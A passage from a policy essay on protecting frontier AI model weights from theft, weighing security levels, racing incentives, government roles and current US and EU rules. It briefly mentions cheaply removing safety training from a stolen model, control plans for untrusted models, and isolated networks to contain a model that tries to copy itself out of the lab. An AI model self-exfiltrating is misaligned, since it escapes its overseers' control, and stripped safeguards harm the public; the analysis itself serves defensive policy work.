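People who favour strict security reply that a theft could undo a lab's safety work. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open model, for a few hundred dollars, and a thief could do the same to a stolen model. Ladish also pointed out that labs' plans for using models they don't fully trust depend on a cautious developer. An organisation that steals a model to catch up is unlikely to be cautious. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data would also help contain a model that tried to copy itself out of the lab.

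Stronger security hinders safety research by restricting access to the model. A lab can reduce this problem by reserving a fixed share of approved staff places and protected computers for safety teams, who can also develop their methods on weaker models first. It would be odd to protect the research by leaving the model easy to steal, but a lab that adopted SL5 without reserving this access could easily end up barely understanding its own model.

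### Partial security against a determined state

A lab might spend billions on SL4 and still lose its weights to an OC5 operation. One successful theft by a state is enough to end a national lead. The spending could also give executives false confidence, leading them to build more dangerous models than they would if they expected a theft.

But criminal groups could steal models too. If ten groups each had an independent 20% chance of stealing a particular model, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89%. Better security that cut each group's chance to 2% would lower the overall chance to 18%, even if it did nothing to stop a state. A government that steals a model also has reasons to keep it away from terrorists and rival governments, though it might not guard its copy well.

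Partial security can also work against a state that isn't trying its hardest. Ladish thought that the strongest states could break into almost any target, but that the expense forced them to choose. Similarly, Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that labs only had to improve their defences faster than China increased its efforts, because he thought China had not yet understood how important AGI would be. That assumption is harder to make in 2026, now that Chinese companies have run distillation campaigns with tens of millions of exchanges.

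Partial security is therefore clearly worth having for anyone who worries about misuse by criminals or terrorists. For someone who cares only about America's lead over China, it mainly gives the lab time to prepare stronger security, and is worth much less if the lab doesn't use that time.

### Secrecy, racing and power

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security could make an AI race worse. The first company or country to build AGI could dominate all the others if its model were impossible to steal, which would give everyone a strong reason to race. That reason would be weaker if anyone could steal any model, because nobody would profit much from training one first.

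The theory predicts that nobody would invest much while governments can steal models, but the author notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. This is probably because a spy agency's secret copy doesn't take a company's customers, so investors have little to fear from it. The argument works better for governments that want military power than for companies that want sales. The author also leaves out misuse, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about it.

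A more immediate problem is that stronger security can reduce scrutiny, because rules that hide a project from spies also hide it from most of the lab's own staff. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were already trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. In a lab with SL5 security, a few executives could control a very powerful model that hardly anyone else knew about.

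However, inspectors can do their work without a copy of the model, as long as they have access to it. METR's researcher could test Anthropic's monitoring without taking any weights. A law could require labs to admit inspectors and let staff report problems to the inspectors in confidence. Labs may not do enough of this voluntarily, because secrecy also protects them from embarrassment.

### Run it, advise it or regulate it

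Supporters of a government project argue that several labs are harder to protect than one. If five labs have similar models and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one loses them is 67%. A single project could also build security into a new data centre from the start. Harris and Harris want the project to work closely with intelligence officers who disrupt rival projects abroad.

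Ladish was open to partial nationalisation, but he gave good reasons not to hand everything to the government. Hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, government salaries are too low to attract the best engineers, and most of the best defenders work for technology companies. He was also "quite worried" about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology. Harris and Harris share this worry and propose controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use a superintelligent model alone.

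In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that proposed assessing, but not building, a "centralized, highly secure" AGI project under the Pentagon. It also called for strategies to protect model weights and the core insights behind them.

The government could instead advise labs. Ladish thought the government's greatest strength was its experience of carrying out attacks. A commercial tester can't legally plant a spy in a lab or compromise a supplier without permission, so its tests don't show how the lab would cope with a state that does both. Lawfare reports that the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year already requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. But a lab that follows such guidance still has to pay for the security measures, so labs that ignore the advice get ahead.

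Regulation deals with this directly, because a common minimum standard makes every lab it covers accept some of the same delay. But American rules don't bind Chinese labs, and officials may end up checking documents instead of the security itself, as happened with many defence contractors.

These roles can be combined. Since no lab wants to pay for stronger security alone, a common minimum seems the most necessary part, and government hackers could test whether it was high enough. The case for a full government project is much more speculative, because it depends on superintelligence being close and on the government being competent enough to build it and restrained enough to be trusted with it.

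### What the law requires

Neither American nor EU law requires every frontier lab to reach a particular RAND level. The table compares three sets of rules in force with the most detailed federal bill.

| Rules | Who is bound | Attacker they have in mind | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have used over 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million | Insiders and outsiders of unstated ability | The state attorney general, with no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
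| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU; the code covers only companies that sign it | At least insiders and non-state outsiders, under the code | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon | The most capable hackers, for the most capable systems | The Pentagon, under a framework it has to write | None in the section itself |
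| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | None named | A yearly independent audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order; $1 million per violation per day for breaking the security, reporting and audit rules |

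SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects its unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. But the company chooses the standard, so it can comply by promising modest security and delivering it.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to the definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a lab would probably not have to report a spy agency stealing a model and using it quietly. Illinois passed its own law on frontier developers in July 2026, but its first disclosure rules don't start until January 2027 (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

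The EU's AI Act goes further and requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can use the 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it have to state which attackers they aim to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This aim is close to that of SL3. The code's measures include encryption, background checks and a register of every place that holds the weights. Companies have to report serious breaches, including stolen weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt.

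OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The code exempts a model from the security measures if a more capable one is free to download. This is sensible, because hardly anyone would steal the weaker model. The Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules only since August 2026, so it isn't yet clear how strictly it will interpret "adequate".

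Section 1513 is the most ambitious of the rules in force. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command. The section covers the methods used to develop a model as well as its weights, so it also addresses Aschenbrenner's main concern. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development, the same trade-off as in his 10% example.

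But it applies only to systems the Pentagon acquires. It may not cover a lab's best unreleased model, and a lab can avoid it altogether by not selling to the Pentagon. The section gives the Pentagon 180 days to report on its progress but sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* points out that the framework must extend existing schemes such as CMMC, and the Pentagon has suspended CMMC's outside assessments. A contractor that broke the rules could lose its contract, and one that lied about its security could face a fraud claim like the one MORSECORP settled.

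The executive branch can also act without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that Anthropic temporarily disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't quickly exclude only foreigners. The department lifted the controls within three weeks. It had acted because of a reported way around the models' safeguards, not weak protection for the weights, but it could presumably make future licences depend on security. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, by contrast, set up voluntary cooperation on testing frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing.

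Several bills would require more. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, resembles SB 53 but would let a new official at the Commerce Department set minimum requirements. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, these would apply to the whole safety framework, including weight protection. The official could therefore demand something like SL3 or SL4, or very little. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in this area, so they would find it hard to make up for a weak federal minimum.

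The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, without SB 53's condition that someone gets hurt. However, the official could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so more of the models worth stealing could fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

The penalties look small beside the cost of security. A 10% slowdown at a lab with a $10 billion budget would waste $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's $1 million penalty. Even a full year of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of $1 million a day would total only $365 million for one violation. The Act's $10 million fine applies only to a lab that defies an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The EU could fine a company with $30 billion in turnover up to $900 million.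 At least in California, the former OpenAI researcher's remark about a slap on the wrist seems fair, although a public lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine.

Other proposals are narrower:

- The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would cover companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Its definition of an incident includes credible evidence of an attempt to steal weights.
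- A House bill that Cybersecurity Dive describes would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect model weights.
- The American AI Security Act would let the NSA test powerful models before release for their use in cyberattacks and weapons. It is mainly about what the models can do, not how well the labs guard them.

The next annual defence act is further along than the other bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but Congress still had to pass it. The other bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any that haven't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
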